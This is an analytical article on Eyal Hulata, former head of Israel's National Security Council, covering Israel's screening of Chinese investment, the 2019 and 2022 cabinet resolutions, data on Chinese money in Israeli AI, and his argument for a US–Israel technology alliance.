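# Eyal Hulata on US–China technology competition and Israel's position

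## Who Hulata is, and how Chinese investment became a dispute between Israel and the United States

Eyal Hulata is an Israeli physicist and former intelligence official. From August 2021 to January 2023 he headed Israel's National Security Council (NSC), the staff in the prime minister's office that coordinates security policy. When he took the post, Israel and the United States were already in a dispute over Chinese investment. Since leaving, he has argued in Washington for a closer technology alliance between the two countries.

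The dispute is part of a competition between the United States and China over technologies that both governments see as sources of military and economic strength. The US government calls these critical and emerging technologies, and counts AI, semiconductors and quantum computing among them. Many are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. The same drone, for example, can survey a field or find a target. Israel has a great deal of such technology for a country of its size. It also relies on American arms, and by 2019 China was its second-largest trading partner.

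### A physicist from the Mossad

Hulata, born in 1976, trained in Talpiot, the Israeli army's elite programme for technology leaders, and took a first degree in physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He received a doctorate in physics from Tel Aviv University in 2011 for work on neural networks. His supervisor, Eshel Ben-Jacob, studied networks of living nerve cells, and the papers he and Hulata published together are about recording and measuring the cells' electrical activity. The doctorate therefore doesn't by itself make Hulata a specialist in machine learning.

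Most of Hulata's career is out of public view. When Prime Minister Naftali Bennett chose him as national security adviser in July 2021, Bennett's office said he had served 23 years in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, according to JNS's *Bennett taps former Mossad official as national security adviser*. He had run the agency's Technology Division and its Strategic Planning and Policy Division. Between the Mossad and the National Security Council, he spent a few months as chief product officer of Pagaya, an Israeli financial technology company.

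Ministers approved Hulata as national security adviser in July 2021, and he was to start on 15 August, according to JNS's *Israeli Cabinet approves Eyal Hulata's appointment as national security adviser*. His employer's biography, FDD's *Eyal Hulata*, dates his term slightly early, from July. Anything Israel did about China before 15 August was under his predecessor, Meir Ben-Shabbat. Hulata served Bennett, then Yair Lapid, and then, for about ten days, Benjamin Netanyahu, who returned to power at the end of December 2022. The Algemeiner's *Hangebi Takes Over as Israel’s National Security Adviser* (2023) describes an orderly handover to Tzachi Hanegbi, a former minister, that included a joint meeting with Netanyahu.

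FDD's short biography of Hulata lists three pieces of work from his time in office: coordinating the national effort on Iran, coordinating the maritime border agreement with Lebanon, and co-chairing a strategic consultation group with Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The list does not include China. A short biography leaves things out, but the selection suggests what Hulata and his employer think he should be known for.

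The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on both Iran and China. Hulata was the first foreign visiting fellow at its headquarters and is now a senior international fellow. He also advises energy and sustainability start-ups, according to *Eyal Hulata*, a profile that the Estonian think tank ICDS updated in April 2026.

Hulata has apparently not gone back into government, though the timing would suit him. After Israel's election on 27 October 2026, President Isaac Herzog asked Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief, to form a government. Al-Monitor's *What Israel's next government could look like as Eisenkot divides top posts* (2026) reports that coalition deals reached by 2 December would make Lapid foreign minister and Bennett finance minister, returning both of the prime ministers who relied on Hulata to senior posts. But his old job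 as head of the NSC seems to be going to Nitzan Alon, a reserve general. On 7 December IsraelInfo's *Айзенкот намерен назначить главой СНБ своего бывшего соратника по Генштабу* relayed a report by the broadcaster Kan that Eisenkot intends to appoint him. No public post for Hulata had been announced by then.

### What the head of the NSC can and cannot decide

Netanyahu's first government created the NSC in 1999, and a 2008 law set its duties. Its staff prepare discussions for the government and the Security Cabinet, the committee of ministers that makes the main security decisions. They gather the positions of ministries and agencies, recommend a policy, and check whether the decision is carried out. The head of the NSC is also the prime minister's national security adviser and deals directly with counterparts abroad, especially the one in the White House.

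The head of the NSC has no vote, and the prime minister can ignore the council's advice or dismiss its head. Netanyahu dismissed Hanegbi in October 2025. Hanegbi acknowledged disagreements between them, according to Lazar Berman's *Netanyahu fires national security adviser Hanegbi, who acknowledges disagreements*, and had reportedly opposed a strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar.

Hulata describes the job in broader terms than the law does. In Jewish Insider's *Netanyahu’s inner security circle faces transition at pivotal wartime moment* (2026), he calls it "critical and central for shaping, planning and overseeing the execution" of security policy. Netanyahu had by then left the post without a permanent holder for months, which Hulata saw as a sign of disregard for organised staff work. The two descriptions are compatible, because an adviser who writes the paper that ministers debate has real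 influence on the result but cannot make them adopt what he proposes. Hulata very likely saw a measure that Israel adopted while he was in office, between August 2021 and January 2023, but its adoption doesn't establish that he wanted it in that form, or at all.

### How Israel came to want Chinese money

Israel and China opened diplomatic relations in 1992, and arms sales were part of the relationship until the United States pressed Israel to stop. In 2000 Israel pulled out of a deal to supply China with the Phalcon, an airborne early-warning system, and in 2005, again under American pressure, it stopped servicing Harpy drones it had sold to China. In *Israel and American-Chinese Rivalry* (2023), Ehud Eiran, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, treats the Harpy affair as the end of direct arms deals, at least as far as is publicly known.

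Civilian business then grew quickly. Netanyahu, who became prime minister again in 2009, thought Israel was missing out on the Chinese market. In May 2013, just after he visited China, his cabinet made economic relations with the country a priority. The two governments opened talks on a free trade agreement in 2016. In March 2017 Netanyahu and President Xi Jinping announced an "innovative comprehensive partnership". It covered agriculture, finance, medical services and especially environmental technology, and provided for joint laboratories, innovation parks, exchanges of young technical staff and a centre for technology transfer.

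Nothing on that list was military. But in December of the same year the Trump administration published a National Security Strategy that named China as a competitor seeking to erode American security and prosperity, and technology was a large part of the complaint. From then on, American officials were bound to see a programme for moving Israeli know-how to China differently than Israeli officials did.

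Israel gained trade, builders and investment from its ties with China. Eiran puts two-way trade at about $1.07 billion at the start of the century and $11.9 billion in 2020, when it made up roughly a tenth of Israel's foreign trade, although only a third of it was Israeli exports. Chinese companies worked on the tunnels under Mount Carmel, a section of the port of Ashdod and the first line of Tel Aviv's light rail. Chinese investors bought Tnuva, a large dairy company, and Adama, which makes agricultural chemicals, and put money into start-ups and venture capital funds.

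Chinese investment in Israel was smaller than the dispute over it might suggest. China supplied 6% of foreign direct investment in Israel between 2012 and 2021, compared with 64% from the United States, according to figures Eiran takes from an Israeli government report. Chinese investment in start-ups peaked around 2018 and then fell. Eiran thinks this was partly because Israeli founders worried that a Chinese shareholder would hurt their sales in America. If so, American displeasure helped limit Chinese investment before Israel had a law to do so.

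Israel could have done without the 6%. It would have been harder to replace low-cost builders of railways and ports, and a market of that size, which makes it understandable that Netanyahu wanted to keep both relationships. He was trying to find out how much civilian business with China the United States would tolerate, not choosing between the two as allies. The United States had committed $38 billion in military assistance over ten years, while China was selling advanced weapons to Israel's neighbours.

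### What the United States objected to

American officials had at least three worries about Chinese investment, though they tended to speak of it as one problem. A remedy for one worry would not necessarily help with the others.

One concern was spying through infrastructure, and the standard example is Haifa. Shanghai International Port Group (SIPG), a Chinese port operator, won a tender in 2015 to run a new terminal there for 25 years. In 2018 Gary Roughead, a retired admiral who had led the US Navy, warned at a conference in the city that a Chinese operator could track the movements of US Navy ships calling at Haifa and observe their maintenance. He did not report that any spying had taken place. Israel still kept the contract, which it had signed before the US strategy of 2017. Eiran notes that Israelis who favoured business with China argued hardest for deals already agreed.

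Israel was more careful with telecommunications. Its networks used no Chinese components, the result of a quiet decision that the government never declared, according to *The COVID New (Ab)Normal*, by Eyal Propper, a former Israeli consul general in Shanghai, and Daniel Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel. Writing in 2020, they suggested a similar general rule: Chinese companies might help build strategic facilities where the construction itself is not sensitive, but Israel should keep full control of running them. The light rail tunnels could pass that test, but Haifa could not, because SIPG was hired to run the terminal.

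Another worry was the loss of dual-use technology through investments such as a Chinese stake in an Israeli start-up. An investor may gain access to a company's engineers, code and plans without anyone exporting a weapon, so the ban on arms sales that Israel had accepted in the 2000s did not cover such investments. The same concern affected the free trade talks, which had produced no agreement by 2023. Eiran attributes this partly to Washington's unease about how a deal would affect the transfer of Israeli technology.

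The remaining worry, Chinese influence over an ally, is the least concrete. Propper and Shapiro argue that an economic presence can lead to political deference, and they point to countries that backed a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council endorsing China's treatment of the Uighurs. They offer no similar example from Israel, and they think American military aid and Chinese arms sales to Israel's neighbours all but guarantee that Israel will not lean towards China in the foreseeable future. The worry about Israel therefore rested on an analogy with countries that had much less reason to stay close to the United States.

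### The pressure of 2019 and 2020

Axios' *Scoop*, an August 2019 report based on unnamed Israeli ministers and American officials, gives the best account of how the pressure worked inside the Israeli government. According to the White House officials, President Trump warned Netanyahu that March that failing to deal with Chinese investment could harm defence and intelligence cooperation. Netanyahu replied that he understood the sensitivities but wanted a balanced policy that would not damage relations with China. In June he promised John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, that the cabinet would adopt a system for monitoring Chinese investment before the September election.

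Ben-Shabbat, then head of the NSC, brought a draft to the Security Cabinet in July. The Foreign Ministry attacked it as too weak, chiefly because it left out high-tech companies, the Americans' main concern. The Finance Ministry feared that tight rules on Chinese investment in technology might harm Israeli companies and push them to take their business abroad. Netanyahu postponed the vote and sent Ben-Shabbat back for more consultations. The episode illustrates the job Hulata would take over two years later, in which the adviser drafted policy but the prime minister decided when to end disputes among the ministries.

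In October 2019 the cabinet set up an advisory committee on the national security aspects of foreign investment. Its powers were modest, and the United States soon grew impatient. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, flew to Israel in May 2020, shortly before the government was due to pick a builder for Soreq 2, a large desalination plant. Hutchison Water, based in Hong Kong, lost the tender. Propper and Shapiro write that Israel had received a clear message not to hire a Chinese-backed company, while Eiran says only that Pompeo seemed to have signalled a preference. Neither account shows that Hutchison would otherwise have won.

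By 2021 Israelis disagreed more about the terms on which to heed the United States than about whether to do so. Most of the foreign policy and defence establishment accepted the American concerns. According to Eiran's survey of the debate, some of those who accepted them wanted compensation for giving up Chinese business, and others warned against following Washington blindly. Hulata's position at the time is unknown. No public statement by him about Haifa, Soreq 2 or the 2019 draft has come to light, which is unsurprising because he spent nearly all of those years in the Mossad.

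### The evidence for Hulata's views

There is more evidence for the period after August 2021, but its quality is uneven. Official records are reliable about what governments did and who attended meetings, but they are poor evidence of what any one person thought. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Incoming Israeli National* (2021) is typical. It lists Iran and the normalisation of Israel's relations with Arab and Muslim countries among the subjects of a first meeting with Hulata, and reports that the two men agreed to consult closely. Officials write such summaries to be acceptable to both sides, so this one would probably have left out any disagreement about China.

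A text that Hulata signed is much stronger evidence, because he can be held to it. If he signed it with others, he accepted every sentence, though he may not have written or cared much about a particular one. The transcript of a public event best shows what he emphasises when nobody has edited him, because it gives his own words and the question that prompted them. But speakers improvise, so a remark he made once on a panel should count for less than an argument he has repeated in print.

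Press reports need the most care. A direct quotation, like the one in Jewish Insider, is good evidence of what Hulata said, but the reporter chose the subject, and reporters mostly ask him about Iran, Gaza and Netanyahu. If he doesn't mention China in such articles, that may be only because nobody asked. An unnamed official's account of what the NSC wanted is weaker evidence, since it may reflect the view of a ministry that was arguing with the NSC at the time.

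## Screening Chinese investment while Hulata headed the National Security Council

Investment screening is government review of foreign purchases and contracts for national security risks. When Hulata took office in August 2021, Israel relied on an advisory committee that Netanyahu's cabinet had created in 2019, which American officials and senior Israeli officers thought too weak. The Security Cabinet strengthened it in October 2022, three months before Hulata left. Press accounts wrongly presented the new rules mainly as lower limits on foreign stakes, which could mislead readers about whether Israel would review a Chinese stake in an Israeli AI company.

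### How a case moves through the committee

Anyone who holds more than 5% of an Israeli insurer needs a permit, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Foreign Direct Investments in Israel*. A Chinese company seeking such a stake would therefore apply to the insurance regulator. The next steps would follow Resolution B/41 of 12 October 2022, the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2022).

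If the regulator thinks the purchase might harm national security, it may ask the committee for an opinion. The committee can also invite the regulator to ask, but the regulator can refuse. The Finance Ministry's chief economist chairs the committee, and the other members come from the NSC, the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry. The NSC passes the question to the Mossad, the Shin Bet (the domestic security service), the Foreign and Defence ministries and the National Cyber Directorate, then gives the committee its own written opinion.

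The committee considers whether a foreign party would gain enough influence, or learn enough, to harm Israel's security or foreign relations. It must also consider economic effects and Israel's international commitments. It has 45 days to answer and can take 15 more. Its members must all agree, and if they don't, the committee sends no answer, which counts as no objection. The regulator then makes the decision and can go against the committee's advice. The regulator can consider national security only if the law governing its work allows it to.

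Under the unanimity rule, a member who disagrees can stop the committee's opinion but not the deal itself, because the regulator is free to approve a deal without an opinion. Axios' *Israel forms committee to monitor Chinese investments amid Trump pressure* (2019) overstated members' power when it reported that each could veto deals with China. The NSC can't block a deal on its own, and a Finance Ministry that worries about scaring off investors can stop the committee from issuing an opinion the NSC wants.

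Other countries have given such committees more power. Doron Ella compared them with Israel's in *A Regulatory Mechanism to Oversee Foreign Investment in Israel*, written for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv just after the 2019 decision. The American equivalent, CFIUS, works under a statute and advises senior political leaders, and such systems often require investors to report deals. Israel's committee is based on a cabinet resolution, advises regulators who choose to consult it, and does not review transactions that need no government approval.

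### American pressure from August 2021 to January 2022

According to Hussain's *Israel steps up scrutiny of Chinese investments under pressure from US*, CIA director William Burns raised Chinese involvement in Israel's economy and technology sector with Bennett in Jerusalem in August 2021. In October, Hulata took a large delegation to Washington for talks with a US team led by Sullivan. The Jerusalem Post reported that Biden administration officials spoke to him about the threat from Chinese investment in infrastructure and high-tech, and urged Israel to screen it more strictly. The newspaper did not report a reply from Hulata.

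The same article described a proposal that would have given Hulata much more power over investment screening. Senior defence officials, including top officers in the army and the Shin Bet, wanted to replace the Finance Ministry's committee with a new one under the NSC, led by the prime minister. They feared Chinese espionage and a rift with Washington. Most groups bidding to build two new light rail lines in Tel Aviv included Chinese companies, and other officials worried that shutting them out might lead Beijing to cut economic ties. Bennett, who had opposed restrictions on Chinese investment before he became prime minister, had not decided.

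On 14 December 2021 the United States and Israel held their first wide-ranging consultation on China since Biden took office. Axios' *Biden administration presses Israel on Chinese investments* revealed the meeting in January 2022. Deputy national security advisers led it, so Hulata's deputy spoke for Israel. The two sides compared their policy reviews but made no decisions. Israel had wanted to keep the talks quiet because it feared Beijing's reaction. A week later Sullivan visited Israel, where he raised Chinese infrastructure projects and cyberattacks with Bennett and Lapid and asked for a united front.

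An unnamed senior Israeli official told Axios that Israel was now more open with the Americans and more mindful of their concerns, but would not give up "doing things with China that the U.S. is not avoiding". This is the clearest account of the government's position at the time, but nothing connects the official with Hulata.

Israel's main concession to Washington that winter was to share information about its dealings with China. The newspaper Haaretz reported on 3 January, without naming a source, that the government had promised to keep Washington "in the loop" about significant deals with Chinese firms and would re-examine any that the United States opposed. Hussain, who relayed the report, adds that Israel gave the Americans advance notice of high-level talks with China. At one such meeting later that month, Lapid and China's vice-president, Wang Qishan, agreed a three-year plan for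 cooperation in fields that included science and technology, so Israel was still expanding its official technology ties with China while reassuring Washington about them.

### What changed in October 2022

The resolution of October 2022 replaced Resolution B/372 of 30 October 2019, the Israeli Government Secretariat's *Establishment of a Process and Mechanism for Examining National Security Aspects* (2019). The main differences are these:

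| | B/372 (2019) | B/41 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies count as foreign | Those that Israelis do not control | Those that a foreigner controls or holds at least 20% of; in unusual cases, those with a foreign "stakeholder" |
| Referral by a regulator | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government tenders | No special rule | Tender committees must refer bids in fields the regulator has defined |
| Foreign Ministry | Listed as a participant in one clause and an observer in another | Full member |
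| Time to answer | 30 days | 45 days, or 30 for tenders, with up to 15 more |

The 20% in the resolution is a test of whether an investor counts as foreign, not of how much it buys. A company owned in Shanghai was foreign under both resolutions, regardless of how large a stake it wanted in an Israeli bank. Most published accounts get the percentages wrong. Axios' *Israel to increase reviews of foreign investments after U.S. pressure*, which relied on two unnamed Israeli officials, reported that the committee would review investments worth more than 20% of a company, or more than 5% in sensitive cases. In FDD's *Wary of China, Israel Toughens Screening of Foreign Investments* (2022), Jonathan Schanzer and Enia Krivine described a threshold that fell from 50% ownership to 20%.

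The other two numbers aren't in the resolutions. The 2019 text used control as its test, and an extra clause covered companies registered abroad that had no controlling shareholder and no Israeli holding 25%. The 5% apparently comes from the word "stakeholder" in the 2022 text, a term taken from Israel's Companies Law. Under that law, a stakeholder is generally anyone who has 5% of the shares or votes or can appoint a director.

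The change still mattered because it extended the rules to Israeli companies with large foreign shareholders. A building firm with Israeli owners and a 25% Chinese shareholder, which the old rules treated as Israeli, now counts as foreign, and a regulator can refer its concession application.

Accounts also disagree about whether referral became compulsory. Schanzer and Krivine wrote that regulators would define criteria making it compulsory, while the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande still called it voluntary after the change. The firm is right about regulators, who had 60 days to consult the committee about which fields they would refer but can still decide whether to refer each case in those fields. Tender committees do have a duty to refer, but only in fields a regulator has defined, and apparently only where the winner needs a regulator's approval. Axios's report that Israel would review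 every foreign investment in a government tender was therefore too broad.

Israel's State Comptroller warned in *Foreign Companies' Involvement in the Construction and Operation of Vital National Infrastructure* (2021) that regulators had no duty to consult the committee and might do so too late. By then the state might let a risky contract stand to avoid paying compensation or offending a foreign government. Since 2022, the stricter rule for tenders has required tender committees in the defined fields to refer bidders at the early screening stage, which deals with the timing problem. For ordinary permits, the Security Cabinet left consultation voluntary.

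Promoting the Foreign Ministry to full membership also gave a committee vote to an opponent of the weak 2019 draft. But under the unanimity rule, each additional full member can also block an adverse opinion. Supervision loosened in one respect, since the committee now reports to the cabinet once a year instead of every six months.

### A Chinese buyer takes 4%, 12% or 30%

The effect of the rules depends much more on the Israeli firm's line of business than on the size of the stake. In the table below, a Chinese company buys the stake, the other shareholders are Israeli, and Israelis keep control of the firm. The first two rows are the same under both resolutions.

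| | 4% | 12% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying into an insurer | No permit needed, so nothing to refer | Permit needed; regulator may refer | Permit needed; regulator may refer |
| Buying into an AI start-up with no sector regulator | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The firm's status if it later seeks a licence, 2019 rules | Israeli | Israeli | Israeli |
| The same, 2022 rules | Israeli | Foreign only if the committee fears significant harm | Foreign |

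In an unusual case, a shareholder with only 4% could make the firm foreign if it had the right to appoint a director. Neither resolution requires the buyer to report the purchase or the regulator to refer it in any of these cases.

The start-up falls outside the system because the resolutions define a foreign investment as one that needs a regulator's approval. The regulators they list deal with finance, transport, communications, energy and water. None of them approves share sales in an ordinary software company, so a Chinese firm could buy the whole start-up without the deal reaching the committee. That changes if, for example, the start-up needs a communications licence or bids for a concession. Separate export controls may also limit the know-how it can hand over.

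Israel left this gap on purpose. The Finance Ministry's fear of driving tech companies abroad had shaped the 2019 rules, and three years later Axios reported that a similar worry about harming the industry had shaped the new ones. *Israeli Cabinet Greenlights Advisory Body for Foreign Investments* (Filut, 2019) reported that Moshe Kahlon, then finance minister, had also prevailed in keeping the committee in his ministry and out of the Defence Ministry.

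### How much Chinese money went into Israeli AI

Chinese investment in Israeli AI was small, which made this gap less serious than it would otherwise have been. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched the company database Crunchbase for investments between 2010 and 2021. CSET's *Financing "The New Oil"* reports that American investors joined 30% of the transactions, and that those deals made up 61% of disclosed capital. Chinese investors joined 3.4% of the transactions, worth $1.38 billion or about 4% of the total. They never took part in more than ten deals in a year, and their activity fell after 2019.

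These shares are approximate. CSET counts 1,031 investments in Israeli AI firms and American participation in 476 of them, which would be 46%. It seems to have counted a deal once for every country represented, which lowers each country's share. If each deal were counted only once, the Chinese share would be about 5%. CSET also credits the full value of a funding round to every country involved, because investors don't disclose how much each contributed, so the Chinese total of $1.38 billion includes money from other countries. The American total of just over $22 billion includes Intel's $15.3 billion takeover of the driver-assistance company Mobileye in 2017. Without it, the American total is about five times the Chinese one instead of sixteen.

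Newer figures, which cover all industries rather than AI alone, are mostly lower still. INSS's *Trends in Chinese Investment in Israel* (May 2026), by Tomer Fadlon and Roy Ben Tzur, puts Chinese investment at $1.63 billion in 2020, or 6.7% of all foreign investment. It fell to $343 million in 2022 and about $39 million in 2023. It recovered to roughly $800 million in 2024, mostly because Playtika, an Israeli firm under Chinese ownership, bought the games company SuperPlay. Preliminary data for 2025 show only five Chinese deals, compared with 76 in 2018. American buyers accounted for about 90% of the value of announced foreign deals in 2025, Europeans for about 7%, and all others, including the Chinese, for the remaining 3%, according to Finance Ministry figures in Arutz Sheva's *זינוק בהשקעות הזרות שנכנסו לישראל* (2026).

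The 2022 resolution can't have caused most of this decline. Chinese investment had dropped by almost four fifths between 2020 and 2022, before the new rules could have had much effect, and neither resolution covered ordinary AI companies. Fadlon and Ben Tzur do think screening was a significant barrier in regulated sectors, but they also attribute the decline to American pressure, greater caution in Beijing, the pandemic and the war that began in October 2023.

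Even a small total could pose a security risk, because a buyer who wants know-how needs only the right company. An investor with a small stake and a board seat may learn more than a passive one who owns a third of the company. CSET found that six of the ten Israeli AI companies that raised the most from deals with Chinese investors worked on autonomous vehicles, synthetic vision, robotics or edge computing (running AI on the device itself), all of which have military uses. None of the ten appeared to market openly to armed forces, and CSET documents no case in which an investor passed their technology to China. The data show that Israeli AI did not depend on Chinese capital, but they can't rule out a damaging leak from a single firm. That risk would justify reviewing a few sensitive deals, including small ones, but the committee has no authority to review a deal when the company has no regulator.

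### Hulata's part in the decision

Hulata heard the American case in person in October 2021, and his deputy took part in the consultations that December. Under both resolutions, the NSC had a seat on the committee and wrote the combined opinion of the security agencies, so his staff were involved in any case that reached the committee. They very likely worked on the 2022 draft too. But according to Ella, the NSC was leading the security agencies' side of the argument against the Treasury as early as 2019, when Ben-Shabbat ran the NSC, so Hulata inherited that position.

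The Security Cabinet under Lapid made the decision. No public statement by Hulata has come to light about either resolution or the plan to move the committee under the NSC. That plan failed, and the Finance Ministry kept the chair. Hulata may have wanted control of screening, or he may have preferred to leave it where it was. FDD's praise for the new rules isn't evidence of his opinion, because Schanzer and Krivine wrote it while he was still in office and don't mention him.

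### The mechanism in 2026

The 2022 resolution required the finance minister to publish a draft law settling regulators' authority to consider national security. The draft was due within 180 days, by April 2023. By then Hulata had left and Netanyahu was back in power. In May 2026 INSS still described an advisory mechanism and recommended that Israel strengthen it, and its survey mentions no such law.

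Chinese companies have moved towards business that investment screening doesn't easily cover. State-owned Chinese investors have almost disappeared from Israel since 2023, and most of the remaining Chinese investors are venture capital funds and private investors. In 2025 Chinese firms signed contracts worth about 7 billion shekels to build power plants for Dalia Energy, an Israeli company. Chinese bids for light rail have been less successful, and Fadlon and Ben Tzur suspect that the NSC and the Finance Ministry screened them out without announcing it. They think the larger risks now lie in suppliers, services and access to data, which don't require buying shares.

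The Tel Aviv metro, the largest infrastructure project in Israel's history, has revived the dispute. Of the 33 companies that applied to prequalify for its main tenders, worth about 65 billion shekels, six are Chinese and only two are American, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Вашингтон требует не допускать китайские компании к строительству метро в Гуш-Дане* (2026). The 2022 rules would require a referral at the prequalification stage if the regulator has put metro construction on its list. The American economic attaché raised the matter with a senior Finance Ministry official in July. The ministry, which chairs the committee and can block an adverse opinion on its own, rejected the American concerns and invited American companies to bid.

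## Hulata's case for a technology alliance with the United States

Two weeks before the Security Cabinet adopted Resolution B/41, Hulata was in Washington to open the US–Israel Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology (the Technology Dialogue), a new forum in which the two governments could discuss protecting technology. He and Sullivan chaired its first meeting on 28 September 2022. Hulata pointed to the dialogue as an achievement when he argued for the alliance at an FDD event in April 2025.

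### What the Technology Dialogue promised

Biden and Lapid founded the Dialogue in July 2022, during Biden's visit to Jerusalem. Their joint statement, published by the White House, put the two national security councils in charge and listed four areas of work: pandemic preparedness, trustworthy AI, climate technology and "trusted tech ecosystems". In the last area, the governments would exchange information and "seek to increase coordination" on research security, investment screening and export controls. They also planned an exchange programme in quantum information science. Only India, Japan and South Korea had a comparable dialogue with Washington, according to Axios' *U.S. and Israel launch high-level tech talks, with an eye on China*.

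The AI commitments from the September meeting were mostly civilian and fairly modest. According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries intend to support research on AI in healthcare, including veterans' treatment, and on AI for breeding crops that tolerate climate change. Israel's innovation ministry, the White House science office and the US standards agency, NIST, would share ways of managing AI risks and work on international standards. JNS's *US-Israel economic cooperation 'has not fully utilized its potential,' strategic meetings reveal* also reports a joint team to promote a standard for reliable AI at bodies such as the OECD. The fact sheet includes no AI budget and does not mention chips, computing power or weapons.

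The fact sheet has one sentence on protecting technology, which states that officials "decided on a workplan" to manage risks in research security, export controls and investment screening. It does not describe what the workplan contains.

Neither document names China, but Axios described "trusted tech ecosystems" as a code name for keeping sensitive technology from China, and reported that the Biden administration was worried about Chinese involvement in Israeli university research as well as in companies. Hulata did not name China either when he told reporters that Israel shared the American concerns, and that the issue was not only export controls but "preventing abuse of technology by bad actors". He called the American concerns an opportunity for Israel to strengthen its cooperation with the US government, which suggests that he saw the Dialogue as an exchange in which Israel would take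 protection seriously and get access in return. A senior Israeli official told Axios before the meeting that Israel wanted an understanding on China without limits that would significantly hamper its tech sector.

At the 2025 event, Hulata said his government had managed to "sign a strategic technology collaboration agreement" with the administration. He almost certainly meant the Dialogue, though that was a statement of intentions, and "agreement" makes it sound firmer than it was.

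The moderator, Bradley Bowman of FDD, then credited Hulata with leading the Strategic Consultative Group, which he wrongly described as focused on technology cooperation. That group was a separate channel in which Hulata and Sullivan dealt with Iran. The White House's *Readout from NSC Spokesperson on National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Meeting*, on a consultation between the two men in February 2022, suggests that they usually discussed Iran and its proxies and the danger of further Russian aggression against Ukraine. Bowman's description makes it seem that Hulata spent much more of his term on technology than the record shows.

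### His remarks on China in April 2025

Hulata's only known direct remarks on China's place in Israeli technology came in reply to the last audience question at that event. According to FDD's transcript, *Israeli Innovation and Defense Tech* (2025), Ilana Sherrington Hoffman of Startup Nation Central, a nonprofit that promotes Israel's tech sector, answered first. She called China's role minimal and said most investment and collaboration was still American. Hulata put it more strongly, saying that "most" might suggest 50% when the figure was about 90%, and that there was very little Chinese involvement.

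Hulata said the government regulates so little here because founders know that to succeed they must look "westwards rather than eastwards", so "we don't need this regulation". As national security adviser, he had helped strengthen regulation towards China where it needed strengthening, "mainly on investment in national infrastructure". He thought Israel had done very well on this.

Hulata did not name the resolution, but B/41 fits his description, and the remark is the closest he is known to have come to claiming a role in it. He was also defending the exclusion of ordinary AI start-ups from the committee's reach, on the ground that founders police themselves. Seth Spergel, an American who invests in Israeli cybersecurity companies, agreed on the panel, saying that founders watch who their shareholders are because many hope to sell to the US government one day.

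That argument is reasonable for companies with American prospects, but weaker for those that have failed to raise American money, which would find a Chinese offer hardest to refuse.

Hulata did not say what his 90% was a share of. It is consistent with the American share of foreign deals by value in 2025, but CSET's *Summary of Financing "The New Oil"* gives a much lower American share for AI companies. His claim that there was little Chinese money is better supported.

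Hulata also thought the Americans sometimes blamed their partners too easily. He said much of their complaint came from anxiety about China within the United States, which he could understand after living there. He hoped that Netanyahu's government and the Trump administration were talking sincerely about what still needed fixing.

China features just as little in the announcements of his other appearances. The Hudson Institute billed *Israel's Old and New National Security Challenges*, an early 2023 conversation, as a discussion of his time in office and the decisions facing his successor. For *Strategic Planning in Chaos* (2024), FDD advertised a panel on the security partnership and the lessons of current wars.

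### The argument and its weak points

Hulata has never set out his case for the alliance as a single argument. Put together from his remarks, it has these premises:

1. Open societies give their adversaries ways in.
2. Israel's technology sector takes the American one as its model.
3. Losing the collaboration would hurt Israel's economy.
4. Keeping it would benefit the region.
5. Close ties with China would endanger it.

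No known statement by Hulata contains the last premise. It is inferred here because without it the other four give Israel no particular reason to keep its distance from China. His remark about founders looking westwards comes close, but it is about companies' prospects rather than relations between governments.

In an undated statement for the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, an American organisation on whose advisory council he sits, Hulata writes that "our shared liberal values" give adversaries the methods to infiltrate Western societies. He returned to the theme at FDD while answering a question from his wife about Israel's image abroad. Talking about misinformation, he said the West is "being hacked socially and technologically". He named no country either time. The premise is plausible, but his support for it concerns manipulation of public opinion, which is a different problem from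 a Chinese stake in a robotics company.

Restricting access can also burden companies. JNS reported that Marian Cohen, president of the Israeli Hi-Tech Association, told the delegations in 2022 that companies could find government intervention "cumbersome and restraining". Hulata accepts this, since he wants solutions that keep the tech sector "vibrant and productive", but he gives no rule for deciding when a risk justifies a restriction.

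Assaf Orion, a retired Israeli brigadier general, raises a difficulty for Hulata's relaxed view of regulation. In the debate published as Orion, Feith and colleagues' *Watch the Recording of Our Event on Israel's Place* (2022), he counted 31 or 32 methods by which China acquires foreign technology. Investment is only one of them, and joint academic research is another. He said that screening by itself is like a roadblock with no fence on either side. If he is right, stricter rules for infrastructure leave most of these routes open, and founders' self-interest doesn't close the ones that run through universities.

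Hulata said at FDD that "the role model, I think, of the Israeli tech sector is the United States." He cited Google's acquisition of Wiz, an Israeli cybersecurity company. Three of Wiz's founders had been his cadets in the Talpiot programme.

Cooperation between governments and universities has lagged well behind business of this kind. At the first Dialogue meeting, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then Israel's innovation minister, complained that the United States accounted for only 19% of Israel's joint research with other countries, against 56% for Europe. Other participants said that American economic cooperation with Israel trailed cooperation with other allies. The minister's figures can't establish this, because they compare Israel's partners, not America's, and Europe's share covers many countries. They do show that Israeli scientists have weaker ties to the United States than Israeli founders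 do.

Hulata told the FDD audience that he had seen American intelligence agencies sometimes struggle to integrate with Israel, partly for reasons of trust. He also wanted the BIRD programme, through which the two countries fund joint industrial research, to be ten times bigger, and not only for defence. He added that a larger programme would force Israel's government to spend more on research, because it would have to match the American money.

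If Israel could not continue its technology collaboration with the United States, Hulata said, "this will be very difficult for us as an economy". Israel is not a manufacturing country, so it invents things that America can produce at scale. His main example was air defence, where the components are either made in the United States or engineered jointly with American companies.

He was less sure about AI, which he expected to change how people develop software and what software engineers do. He doubted that Israel was well placed for this change or that "innovation and software is going to be enough". He wanted more science-based companies, for example in quantum computing and energy. Such companies usually need more capital and industrial capacity than software firms, which makes the alliance more important to his argument.

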